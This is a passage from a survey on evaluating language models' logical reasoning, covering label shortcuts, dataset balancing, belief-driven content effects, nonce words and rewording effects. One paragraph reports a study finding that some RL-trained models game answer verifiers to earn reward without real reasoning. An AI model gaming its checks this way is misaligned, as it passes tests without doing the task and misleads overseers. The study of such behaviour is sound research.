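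At depth six, the BERT trained on ordinary Rule-Priority problems scored 95.5% on ordinary problems but 88.3% on balanced ones. The researchers conclude that it had been using the number of rules as a cue. But the balanced problems also seem to be somewhat harder, because a BERT trained on them scored 97.0% on ordinary problems and 94.4% on balanced ones. The first model's larger drop, 7.2 points compared with 2.6, still suggests that it relied on the cue, though less than the 7.2 points alone would imply.

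Balancing also raised the model's accuracy on the other sampler, from 57.3% to 68.1% on Label-Priority problems of depth six. That is still about 29 points below its score on Rule-Priority problems. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to other cues, which is plausible, but the only cue they removed to measure its effect was the number of rules.

Removing several cues at once quickly becomes impractical. If 97.5% of the problems with some combination of features are True, a thousand of them include only 25 False ones. A balanced thousand needs 500, so the program has to generate 20,000 such problems, 20 times as many as it keeps. In general, if a share p of the problems is True, with p above one half, the program has to generate 1 / (2(1 − p)) times as many as it keeps. The next table gives the figures for one combination of values in the Rule-Priority data.

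| Features held fixed | Share True | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times as many |
| 15 facts, average rule length 2.65–2.75 | 97.5% | 20 times as many |
| 15 facts, the same rule length, 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times as many |

These are minimum figures, since other combinations may be even more lopsided.

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) makes a more general case against balancing. In its example, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorize the word pairs, and it will then misjudge "not very good" because the phrase contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would remove this shortcut, but it would also leave nothing to learn, because the same phrase would have to occur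 with both labels. A logic dataset can't be balanced that far, since each problem has only one correct label. For the same reason, some combination of features will always predict the label, and the correct method of reasoning is one way of combining them.

A dataset can also be balanced without discarding millions of problems. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) generates problems much as Rule-Priority does but chooses a provable query half of the time. When a set of premises allows both True and False queries, this makes the label independent of the premises. The number of rules, the number of facts and the average rule length then do not predict the label, either separately or together. The remaining cues link the query to the premises. For example, an adjective that is the conclusion of ten rules is more likely to be provable than an adjective that is the conclusion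 of one.

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* also tries to prevent shortcuts through the way it constructs problems, rather than by discarding some of them. Its generator names the predicates with new random strings in every problem, so no word can become associated with a label. When it spoils a proof to create a wrong answer, it picks the premise to spoil at random from the whole proof, so the premise's position reveals nothing. Such measures work against the cues they were designed for, but they can't show that there are no others.

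### Do the scores of untrained models reflect shortcuts?

SimpleLogic and HANS support the claim that a model trained on a dataset learns its shortcuts, but not the claim that shortcuts inflate the score of a model that has never trained on it. BERT could learn how the number of rules relates to the label because it was trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled problems. A present-day chatbot is typically tested without such training, perhaps with a few solved examples, so it has no comparable opportunity to learn the statistical patterns that sampling leaves in the problems. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend testing with few or no examples partly for this reason.

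Such a model could still have a guessing habit that suits the test. It might tend to answer "yes", or it might go by word order, which is a possible shortcut in WUGNECTIVES, a test of connectives that uses invented words. It might also assume that a long list of demands is impossible to meet. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) suggest this last possibility in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*. They gave models lists of people's likes and dislikes and asked for a food order that would satisfy everyone, or a reply that none existed. Each person has three preferences and is satisfied if at least one is met. A solution nearly always exists when there are few people per dish and almost never exists when there are many, with the change at about 4.3 people per dish. Far from that point, the length of the list is almost enough to tell whether there is a solution.

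GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models did well far from the change but fell to about 10% accuracy near it. This fits a shortcut but doesn't prove one. Ordinary solving programs also take longest near the change, because the problems there are the hardest. Problems with few people also have many correct answers to find. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, did better on the hard problems than the other models did on the easy ones, and its accuracy didn't depend on how many solutions a problem had. So even in early 2025, the evidence for this shortcut did not apply to every model.

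A more direct approach is to measure how accurate a shortcut is on its own, then check how models do on the problems where it fails. For *JustLogic* (2025), a generated test with the labels True, False and Uncertain, researchers wrote a rule that looks only at the words the query shares with the premises. It got 71.8% right, compared with about 33% for random guessing. They then rescored every model on just the problems the rule gets wrong, which needs no new test run. The rule's high score shows that the data contain a shortcut, but only the rescoring can show whether a model depends on it.

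Other tests give models fewer shortcuts to exploit. *PetriBench* (2026) contains problems about Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from place to place according to fixed rules. It also reports an attempt to predict the answers from simple counts, such as the number of places and tokens. On all six tasks, these predictions scored within about five percentage points of a trivial guess, and on two of them they scored worse. This rules out simple counts as an explanation for high scores, although more complicated cues could remain.

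For current models, the claim about scores needs checking separately for each test, and the claim about training matters whenever someone trains a model on generated problems, which people still do. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports large gains from further training on generated problems about cause and effect. It also points out that an earlier study with similar gains did not check whether they came from reasoning or from shortcuts.

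Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its answer passes an automatic check, can have a similar effect. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) examines the train-sorting problems of Helff and colleagues and finds that models trained this way, including GPT-5, sometimes give answers that earn the reward without the intended reasoning. It finds no such answers from the GPT-4 family or Ministral. These shortcuts were much more common on harder problems, with 458 cases in the ten hardest levels and 40 in the ten easiest. They exploit the way a program checks the answer, so balancing the labels would not prevent them.

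Training doesn't always produce shortcuts, however. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes small models that learned to follow a chain link by link, although their reward depended only on the final answer. They solved every test problem, including ones more complex than any in their training. The proof requires the training data to include enough simple cases. The task is much narrower than SimpleLogic, but the result shows that a model can learn the correct procedure from well-chosen examples.

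### Different instances of the same template

The choice of problems also affects the scores of models that have not trained on them, even when all the problems come from one template. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) studied templates for word problems in school mathematics, finance and engineering. In one, a woman peels shrimps at a given rate and sautés them in batches, and the question is how long a given total will take. The name, food and numbers vary, but the steps of the solution stay the same.

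Researchers usually test a random selection of such instances. LPDS ("logic-preserving difficulty scaling") searches for difficult ones instead. It compares a model's internal activity on each instance to its activity on instances of the same template that it answered correctly, and treats a large difference as a sign of difficulty. The search changes one slot at a time, keeps the 16 most difficult instances found so far, and repeats this 15 times.

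The table gives the fall in accuracy on the mathematics templates, relative to the original problems on which they are based.

| Model | Random instances | Instances found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7% | 17.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 9.0% |

Part of each drop may be because the models had seen the original problems in training. That can't explain the gap between the columns, since both are compared with the same originals. With random selection, Qwen-2.5-72B looked almost unaffected by changes to names and numbers, but the search showed that these changes did affect it.

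A model may fail an instance for reasons other than a shortcut. Different numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and Mondorf and colleagues found that many of the errors on moderately difficult instances were small calculation slips. The search also targets failures, so its results describe difficult cases rather than typical ones. All the models were open models from 2024, and none of the templates were for formal logic, so the size of the effect may be quite different for current models on a test like QMFOL.

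An average over random instances can still hide large differences in scores. The researchers sorted the instances from their search into 20 groups by difficulty. Llama-3.1-70B, the steadiest model, stayed above 80% in the 16 easiest groups but scored only 42% in the hardest. The choice of instances also affected training. Llama-3.1-8B initially scored 69% on templates kept out of its training. Its score rose to 73% after further training on the easier instances among those it had failed, and to 83% after further training on the most difficult ones.

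## Should the problems use familiar words, invented words or bare symbols?

A designer usually needs more than one kind of wording, because none of them measures reasoning alone. Familiar words let a model answer from what it knows about the world. Invented words and bare symbols prevent that, but they make the text stranger and the names harder to tell apart. Writing the same problem in two wordings can show how much one of these factors affects a model's answers, as long as nothing else differs between the two versions.

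### Believable conclusions

Reasoning is more accurate when the reasoner's beliefs support the correct answer. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this *content effect* with a pair of *syllogisms*, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Many people accept the first: all students read, and some people who read write essays, so some students write essays. It is *invalid*, meaning that the premises don't entail the conclusion, because the essay writers might all be people who aren't students. Far fewer people make the mistake when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", even though the logic is identical. In a 1983 experiment that the paper cites, people accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

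Lampinen and colleagues gave three tasks to people and to five language models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. The easiest task was to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…" with one of two comparisons. People and models mostly chose correctly, and whether the right answer was absurd made no detectable difference.

The effect was strong on syllogisms. Both people and models tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, whether or not it followed from the premises. Unbelievable conclusions pushed them towards "invalid", but usually less strongly.

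The last task was the Wason selection task, a puzzle from psychology. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the solver must choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct choice is D and 7, since a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but most people choose D and 3. They do much better if the cards stand for drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Lampinen and colleagues found an advantage for realistic rules in people and in all five models, though in two of the models it fell just short of statistical significance. A designer who tested only one-step comparisons would have missed the content effect.

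### How strong is the effect in newer models?

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured this conflation in ten small to medium-sized open models. Half of their 1,280 syllogisms have conclusions that are true in the real world, such as "Some dogs are canines", and half have false ones, such as "Some dogs are cats". The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one model, Qwen2.5-32B.

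| Argument | Conclusion | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Valid | False | 60.9 | 93.1 |
| Invalid | True | 67.5 | 86.7 |
| Invalid | False | 98.0 | 100.0 |

When the model answered directly, it scored 39 points higher on valid arguments if the correct answer agreed with belief than if it conflicted (100.0 against 60.9). On invalid arguments, the gap was 31 points. The content effect is the average of the two gaps, 35 points. Because this measure compares valid arguments only with valid ones, and invalid only with invalid, a general tendency to answer "invalid" doesn't count as a content effect.

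Step-by-step reasoning cut the effect to about 9 points. Across the ten models, the effect ranged from 6 to 42 points with direct answers and from −1 to 15 with reasoning. In the models examined in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), however, the written steps often ended up justifying the believable answer, although the prompt told the model to ignore whether the statements were realistic. Responses were limited to 512 tokens, which may have left little room for checking.

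Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They took a model's average internal activity when it answered "valid" and subtracted the average when it answered "invalid", then did the same for statements it labelled "true" and "false". The two differences were similar, and adding the true-false difference to the model's activity while it assessed an argument could change its answer from "invalid" to "valid". They suspect that the models confuse validity with truth because valid arguments in ordinary texts seldom have false premises.

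Some models now show almost no content effect on short syllogisms. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B were less than two percentage points more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The difference was 47 points for Llama 3.2 3B, a much weaker model.

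That 47-point figure is misleading. Half of the 160 syllogisms use nonsense words such as "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues count their conclusions as unbelievable, so the valid ones are classed as conflicts between logic and belief and the invalid ones as agreements. Their published totals imply that 64 of the 82 agreement problems are invalid, while 58 of the 78 conflict problems are valid. A model that always answered "invalid" would therefore get 78% of the agreement problems right and 26% of the conflict problems, a 52-point gap unrelated to belief. Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing this, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments. The imbalance doesn't undermine the result for the four strong models, because each got at least 97% right in both groups.

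SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, set a task on the content effect for 2026, with the explanation that no existing method fully solved the problem. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the data comprise 960 syllogisms, balanced by validity and believability, and the scoring formula is

Score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)).

The formula penalizes small effects heavily. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a small model extra training on problems in which placeholders replaced the names of real things. The model then got 96.34% right with a content effect of 2.15, so its score was 44.86. A model with 50% accuracy and no content effect would have scored 50.

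Fu, He and colleagues (2026) scored a perfect 100 on the English task with a different method, a system that reduces each syllogism to its form and looks it up in a list of the 24 valid forms. The system in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) translates each statement into a formula and leaves the rest to a theorem prover. This is a sensible way to get correct answers, but the language model only translates, so the score is not evidence about its reasoning.

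### Random strings and Wikipedia topics

The syllogism experiments vary whether a conclusion is believable. In *Disentangling Logic*, Hua, Zhu and colleagues (2024) instead compared problems with a subject matter and problems without one. A program generated 256 formulas at four levels of difficulty. For each formula, they made five versions with random strings of three to five letters and five versions on each of 11 topics from Wikipedia's list of categories, such as health, religion and technology. They left out history because a model could often answer history questions from known facts.

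One of the simplest formulas is "(A or B) → C". The model is told that C is false and asked about B. B must be false, because if it were true, C would be true as well. In the string version, the rule is "(vxkgr or caunc) → ybyz". In the geography version, the rule is that land that has undergone uplift or powerful erosion will have tall, steep mountains. The model is told that a piece of land has no such mountains and asked whether it can be determined if powerful erosion has shaped it.

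The correct answer under the formula is that erosion has not shaped the land. But anyone who knows some geology may hesitate, since erosion also wears mountains down. The two versions differ in more than their subject, because the question changes from asking for the "value" of a string to asking whether something can be determined.

Hua and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, mainly from the Qwen-1.5, Llama 2 and Yi-1.5 families. The larger models did better on problems with random strings than on problems about real topics. The smallest models either did better on the real topics or showed a smaller gap. Earlier researchers had generally reported that models do better with real content, so the larger models' result was a surprise. Across all models, problems about people were the easiest, and those about mathematics and philosophy were among the hardest. QMFOL later found a similar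 weakness on mathematical topics in one of the models it tested.

Larger models may have done better on strings because strings carry no distracting associations, or because the topic versions contain faulty English. Claude 3 Opus wrote and checked the topic versions, and five people reviewed a sample, but one of the paper's printed examples, about statistics, has a broken chain. One rule should end in the statement that the question denies, but it ends in a different statement. A careful model could fail such a problem because it reads accurately. The string versions don't have this risk, since a program makes them by simple substitution.

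The researchers also trained models on 1,280 string problems, after which the models improved on strings but had trouble with topic problems. Training on the same number of topic problems helped with both, and a single topic worked about as well as a mixture. At the hardest level, the advantage of training on topics disappeared, and one model did slightly better on topics after training on strings. Because the training and test problems came from the same 256 formulas, these results concern transfer to new wording, not to new logical structures.

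### Toves and borogoves

*LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) changes the words but keeps the sentence structure the same. Its generator writes every formula both in simple English and in a language built from the invented words of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". "A human chased a donkey that chased it" becomes "A borogove snicker-snacked a tove that snicker-snacked it".

They also divided logical reasoning into three skills:

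- *Symbolization* is translating a sentence into a formula, the reverse of verbalization.
- *Countermodel construction* is showing that an argument is invalid by describing a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Suppose that all raths are uffish and Zindle is uffish. To show that Zindle needn't be a rath, imagine a world with two uffish things, only one of which is a rath, and let Zindle be the other.
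- *Validity judgement* is picking out which of six statements must be true, given three to five premises.

The countermodel problems use only formulas, so they have no English or invented-word version. The researchers tested nine models in mid-2025. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of them and the average for all nine.

| Model | Validity, English | Validity, nonce | Symbolization, English | Symbolization, nonce | Countermodels |
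|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 97 | 95 | 85 | 82 | 89 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94 | 96 | 76 | 71 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 96 | 79 | 76 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 87 | 72 | 74 | 10 |
| Phi-4 | 73 | 80 | 57 | 51 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 46 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Average of all nine | 81.1 | 82.8 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 26 |

The choice of language made very little difference. Phi-4 had the largest gaps, but it did better with nonce words on validity and worse with them on symbolization. With 300 problems in each language, gaps of six or seven points for one model in nine could be due to chance.

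Rabern and colleagues infer that the models don't use word meanings as a guide, but the English sentences gave them little opportunity to do so. The sentences use familiar words to describe arbitrary facts, such as whether every monkey kicked a human, or whether Hazel is happy just in case every donkey chased Lewis, so prior beliefs can't favour one conclusion over another. The result shows that unfamiliar words alone did little harm, which is compatible with the large content effects that Bertolazzi and colleagues found with familiar facts. Carroll's words also aren't entirely new to a model, since the poem is famous and "chortled" has long been in the dictionary.

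The differences between skills were much larger. Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 95% right on validity but only 13% on countermodels. The strict output format could explain some of these failures, but nearly three-quarters of the failed countermodels were properly written and didn't refute the argument. Qwen3-32B was the exception, and its written reasoning was 7.5 times as long as the other models' on average, which suggests that many of their failures came from too little reasoning.

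Rabern and colleagues take these results as a sign that models judge validity by surface patterns rather than the methods of logic. They also trained a small Llama model on 200,000 symbolization and countermodel problems. It gained 84 points on symbolization and 26 on countermodels but lost 6 on validity. This fits their view that the model doesn't use these skills to judge validity, although intensive training on one task can also worsen performance on others.

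### Long random names

Carroll's words are short and easy to pronounce. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested much harsher names, random strings of 20 characters, alongside single letters and words about films such as "dark" and "thrilling". The names stood for the parts of a formula, and models had to choose its correct negation from four options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the largest formulas, with up to 12 levels of nesting. Guessing would give 25%.

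| Model | Letters | Film words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 82 | 82 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82 | 68 | 82 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80 | 82 | 62 |
| o1 | 75 | 80 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 57 | 55 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 35 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 23 | 38 |

In tests by Malek and colleagues, four of the seven models lost between 12 and 18 points when random strings replaced letters. The researchers write that models always did best with letters and worst with random strings, but in their results Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 did slightly better with film words than with letters, and GPT-4o did worst with film words. The choice of names made almost no difference with formulas of only four levels.

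A long random name is hard to copy because it is probably several tokens, and the model has to reproduce each one correctly, whereas a common word may be a single token. Malek and colleagues saw models shorten the strings to single letters while reasoning, which adds another chance to mix them up. The difficulty of copying would also explain why small formulas showed no effect, since large formulas repeat their names many times. The researchers suggest another cause, which is that random strings are an unfamiliar format because logic problems in the training data usually have letters as variables. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, but a designer could do so by comparing common and rare names with the same number of tokens.

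Carefully chosen invented words can avoid most of the copying problem. *QSTRBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about relations in space and time, generates them from three-letter sequences in *Pride and Prejudice* so that they look like English. It keeps only seven-letter words that are at least two letter changes away from every word in an English dictionary. When it renames the relations, it also removes the name of the system they belong to, because a model could otherwise recall the system's rules from its training data.

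### Which comparison isolates which ability?

| What changes | What stays the same | What a gap measures |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the conclusion is believable | The form of the argument and the use of real words | The influence of beliefs |
| Real words or short nonce words | The sentences, with arbitrary facts in both | The effect of unfamiliar words |
| Short names or long random ones | The formula | The ability to copy and keep track of names |
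| Judging an argument or translating it | The language and the underlying logic | The difference between two skills, which may also reflect the answer format |

The table omits the simple contrast between "real" and "abstract" problems because switching from one to the other usually changes several of these things at once. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* argues that formal problems separate reasoning from fluency and background knowledge, but concedes that they bring complications of their own, such as the need to copy long names. Single letters may instead help a model by resembling textbook exercises.

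Nonsense words can also affect the answer directly. In the syllogism task of Lampinen and colleagues, people and models were slightly inclined to answer "valid" when the words meant nothing. In the card task, some models did better with nonsense nouns than with arbitrary but meaningful rules, and the nonsense versions required somewhat different inferences. A nonsense version therefore has its own biases, so subtracting its score from the score on real content doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge. Comparing invented words with real ones, as WUGNECTIVES does for connectives, is still useful if the designer also varies whether the real content supports the answer.

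A small gap between a model's results on ordinary and nonsense wording also needs checking. In the experiment by Poddar and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B gave the same answer to both versions of a syllogism 92% of the time, more often than several better models, because it rejected almost every syllogism. It was right only 59% of the time.

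## What happens when the same problem is told in more natural language?

Models usually do worse, in some comparisons by 25 percentage points or more. Such a drop has three possible explanations. A model may misread the new sentences and reason from the wrong premises. It may read them correctly but reason less well, for example because the text is longer. Or the rewriting may have changed the problem, so the gold label no longer fits and a correct answer counts as an error. The published comparisons rarely separate these explanations, but their details often show which one is more likely.

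### The same kind of problem as a template and as a story

The most direct comparison comes from Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*. They used 2-SAT problems, in which each premise, called a *clause*, joins two simple statements with "or". The question is whether all the clauses can be true at once. In one of their templates, a small problem looks like this:

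- Ann doesn't attend or Ben attends (or both).
- Ann attends or Carl doesn't attend (or both).

The answer is yes, because both clauses are true if Ann and Carl stay away. A model that answers yes also has to list who attends, and a program checks the list against every clause. Without this check, a model could do well on the solvable problems by always answering yes. Llama 3.3 70B came close to this, answering yes to 88.3% of the problems that had no solution.

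The other five templates are about abstract statements, people who have a letter, teams, lit rooms and open doors. The choice of template had little effect on accuracy. The researchers then had a language model turn each clause into a short passage of a detective, spy or heist story. On problems with similar numbers of clauses, accuracy was about 25 points lower with the stories than with the templates. Detective stories were the hardest and heist stories the easiest.

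The rewriting went clause by clause, with one language-model step for writing and another for checking:

1. The writer introduces the characters without stating any rules.
2. For each clause, the writer receives two statements, such as "the butler is innocent" and "the detective is the murderer", and produces two or three sentences conveying that at least one of them is true.
3. The validator reads this clue and picks the two characters it is about from a list.
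4. For each character, the validator chooses between two descriptions, such as innocent or guilty.
5. A program compares these choices with the original clause. If they don't match, the writer tries again. After three failures, a fixed "either … or … (or both)" sentence replaces the clue.

The validator accepted 95.4% of the clues at the first attempt, and 3.3% of the clauses ended up with the fixed sentence. Es-sebbani and colleagues conclude that the stories usually preserve the meaning. But the validator does not check how a clue joins its two statements. For a clause saying that the butler is innocent or the detective is the murderer, it could accept "The butler is innocent, and the detective is the murderer". It could also accept "If the butler is innocent, the detective is the murderer", which allows both statements to be false, the one case that the clause rules out. It might reject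 "If the butler is guilty, the detective is the murderer", which expresses the clause exactly, because it mentions the butler as guilty. The pass rate is good evidence that the right characters appear in the right roles, but weak evidence that the clues preserve the "or".

The researchers think the models make errors because the stories add noise and hide the structure that the templates make obvious, which makes the clauses harder to extract. They also say that models can extract the clauses when told to, but the section they cite for this is about something else. If they are right, the models can read each clue but don't do so reliably while also solving the problem.

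Length is another possible cause. A story with 50 clauses has at least 100 sentences, twice as many as the template version. Adding filler to QMFOL problems did little harm, but that filler was only 600 tokens. The models also had an output limit, and unfinished answers counted as wrong. Of the four models compared, Phi-4-reasoning-plus hit the limit on 30.5% of problems and Phi-4-reasoning on 14.9%. The researchers don't report separate rates for templates and stories, so some of the 25 points may come from answers that were cut off.

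A follow-up experiment could separate the explanations by having each model write down the clauses before solving the problem. Wrong clauses would show that the model misread the story, while correct clauses followed by a wrong solution would show that its reasoning failed. If human readers agreed with the model's clauses and not with the original ones, that would show that the story had changed the problem.

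The six templates differ in subject matter, but all of them put two short statements side by side with "or" between them. The similar scores show that models can handle a change from doors to party guests, which is a much smaller change than going from a template to a story.

### Different words for the same thing

A template uses the same expression every time it mentions a thing, while people often vary their wording. *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of this variation with SoLT, a collection of reworded problems from five existing datasets. The models translate the sentences into formulas, and a *solver* (a theorem prover or similar program) does the reasoning. A wrong answer therefore points to a bad translation or a faulty rewording.

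A two-sentence problem shows what can go wrong:

- Every student has a library card.
- Ann is a pupil.

Most readers would conclude that Ann has a library card. But if a model translates these sentences as student(x) → card(x) and pupil(Ann), the solver treats "student" and "pupil" as unrelated predicates and can't derive whether Ann has a card. The researchers call this *symbol drift*.

A pilot study tested GPT-4 on problems reworded by hand, with at most two changes to each. The table gives the average drop in accuracy for each kind of change, with examples added for illustration.

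| Change | Example | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun or indirect description | "Ann" becomes "she" | 27 points |
| Synonym | "student" becomes "pupil" | 22 points |
| Different part of speech | "is creative" becomes "shows creativity" | 13 points |
| Different sentence structure | "Ann wrote it" becomes "it was written by Ann" | 11 points |

Pronouns and indirect descriptions did the most damage, although hardly any ordinary text does without them.

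SoLT automates the rewording. A program finds every expression that occurs at least twice in a problem and looks up synonyms and paraphrases for it. A language model varies the sentence structure. SoLT then uses an embedding model to score how similar each new sentence is in meaning to the original, and rejects any that score below 0.90. A language model chooses a combination of the remaining sentences that repeats as few expressions as possible. Invented words have no synonyms, so the researchers first replaced those in PrOntoQA with real ones.

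Li and colleagues report that average accuracy fell from 51% to 24%, but these averages don't match their detailed results. Three of the four models in the main experiment averaged between 72% and 88% on the original problems, so even a score of zero for the fourth would leave the mean above 51%. The next table gives averages calculated from the detailed results, with the six tasks weighted equally. It includes a small Llama model tested separately.

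| Model | Original | Reworded | Reworded, with a concept table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 57% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 49% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57% | 31% | 36% |

By these figures, rewording lowered each model's score by 26 to 37 points, so the effect is clearly large even though the headline averages are in doubt.

The last column shows results when the model, before choosing a symbol, checks a table of the expressions it has already translated and reuses the old symbol if the new expression means the same thing. With this check, GPT-4 averaged 90% on the original problems and 81% on the reworded ones, a gap of less than 10 points, compared with 30 without this check. Most of GPT-4's losses therefore came from symbol drift. Instructing the models to use consistent symbols, with examples, brought no significant improvement.

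The rewording could also have changed the meaning of some problems, for example by swapping "student" and "pupil" in a text that reserves "student" for universities, but such changes are unlikely to explain drops of around 30 points. Reviewers rated samples from each dataset between 4.3 and 4.9 out of 5 for keeping the meaning and logic intact. People who tried to solve the problems got at least 94% right in both versions, although the published totals don't quite add up.

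SoLT probably varies wording more than careful writers do. People wrote the problems in FOLIO, yet GPT-4 used almost exactly one symbol per concept on the originals, which suggests that the writers mostly repeated their key terms. GPT-4's accuracy on FOLIO fell from 74% to 44% after SoLT removed most of that repetition. In an experiment on ProofWriter, accuracy declined steadily as the researchers reworded more sentences, so lighter variation does less harm.

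It is also unclear how far the result applies to a model that answers a question directly, since it may treat "student" and "pupil" as the same thing without choosing a symbol for either. The tested models were old, ranging from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025. For present-day systems, SoLT is mainly a warning about pipelines that pass a model's formulas to a solver, where one inconsistent name can break a proof.

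### Rewriting the formula as well as the words

Two studies from 2026 replaced the formulas in a problem with logically equivalent ones and put the results into English. This changed both the logical form and the wording, so the studies can't isolate the effect of either. The new sentences are also less natural than the old ones, since few people would express a simple rule with several negations. The studies are still relevant because ordinary language has many equivalent ways to state a rule, and a model that can apply the rule in one wording should be able to apply it in the others.

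Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, made the more extreme changes. Their test, LogiQAte, includes 272 logic problems based on FOLIO. GPT-4o simplified each problem and then obscured its premises. It was told to apply at least four nested logical transformations to each premise. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models saw no solved examples.

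| Model | Simplified | Obscured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 92 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 86 | 74 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78 | 68 |
| QwQ-32B | 77 | 61 |

GPT-5 went from the highest score to the lowest. Borah and colleagues infer that models rely on surface patterns instead of understanding. But some of their rewritten premises don't mean the same as the originals, and a model that reads those premises accurately will be marked wrong.

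Their main example turns "Humans are mammals" into a denial that, if something is not an animal, some human is not a mammal. In logic, denying an "if" statement means that its condition is true and its result is false. The new sentence therefore still means that all humans are mammals, but it adds the claim that something is not an animal.

This addition may be harmless, but rewording a problem about the video game *The Legend of Zelda* changed its logic. In the original, any game that sells more than a million copies gets into the Top 10. In the obscured version, selling a million copies is "a necessity for it not to be excluded". That reverses the rule, because a game now needs a million sales to get in but may reach a million and still be left out. GPT-5 answered, in line with the new rule, that Zelda's sales don't guarantee it a place, and was marked wrong. Another premise in the same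 problem contradicts itself if read as a formula, so the problem may have no sensible label.

A family puzzle from another part of LogiQAte has a similar fault. In the original, a man called V points to a boy and calls him the son of the only son of V's grandfather, which makes the boy V's brother. The obscured version replaces "my grandfather" with "my great-grandfather's only grandson". That grandson is V's father, whose only son is V, so the boy is V's son. GPT-5 answered "son", but the gold label is still "brother".

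Two human reviewers checked the rewritten problems and missed these mistakes. A theorem prover also checked the logic problems, though not the family puzzles. But GPT-4o had produced the new formulas and English together, and the prover could confirm only that the formulas were equivalent, not that the English matched them. A handful of printed examples can't show how common the mistakes are, but there is some evidence that they are rare. The researchers report that undergraduates scored up to 99% on both versions of the questions, which would be impossible if many labels were wrong. Even so, GPT-5's 42-point drop shouldn't be attributed entirely to a failure of reasoning. Two smaller models have identical scores on the simplified and obscured problems under all three prompting methods, which looks like a copying error.

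Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, made a more restrained comparison, keeping the facts and the question the same and rewriting only the rules. One version changed "if p, then q" to "not p, or q", another added two negations that cancel out, and a third changed "p or q" to "not both not-p and not-q". A fourth mixed these methods. The accuracy of o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B was up to 20 points lower on the mixed version than on the original. Between 21.1% and 37.5% of the answers changed, about 20 points more than when the models answered the original problems again. Listing the equivalence rules in the prompt helped little, raising Gemini's accuracy on the mixed version from 67.7% to 70.4% and lowering Qwen's from 66.9% to 66.1%.

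Some of the new sentences are ambiguous. One published example, with its vocabulary simplified here, rewords the rule "If Aurora paints or draws, she teaches" as "It is not the case that Aurora paints or draws, or she teaches". If Aurora draws but doesn't paint, the original rule implies that she teaches. The new sentence has three possible readings, depending on how much of it "it is not the case" applies to.

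| What the sentence denies | Formula | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora paints or draws | ¬(P ∨ D) ∨ T | Aurora teaches |
| Aurora paints | ¬P ∨ D ∨ T | Nothing about teaching |
| All three statements | ¬(P ∨ D ∨ T) | The premises contradict each other |

Here P, D and T stand for painting, drawing and teaching, ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The comma favours the intended reading, shown in the first row, but English lacks the brackets that a formula uses to exclude the other two. Ambiguity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Liu and colleagues also trained small models on problems with ordinary "if" rules and tested them on the rewritten ones. In one such experiment, Llama 3.1 8B got 70% of the original problems right, but 60% to 61% of those rewritten by each of the three methods, including the two whose published examples don't have this ambiguity.

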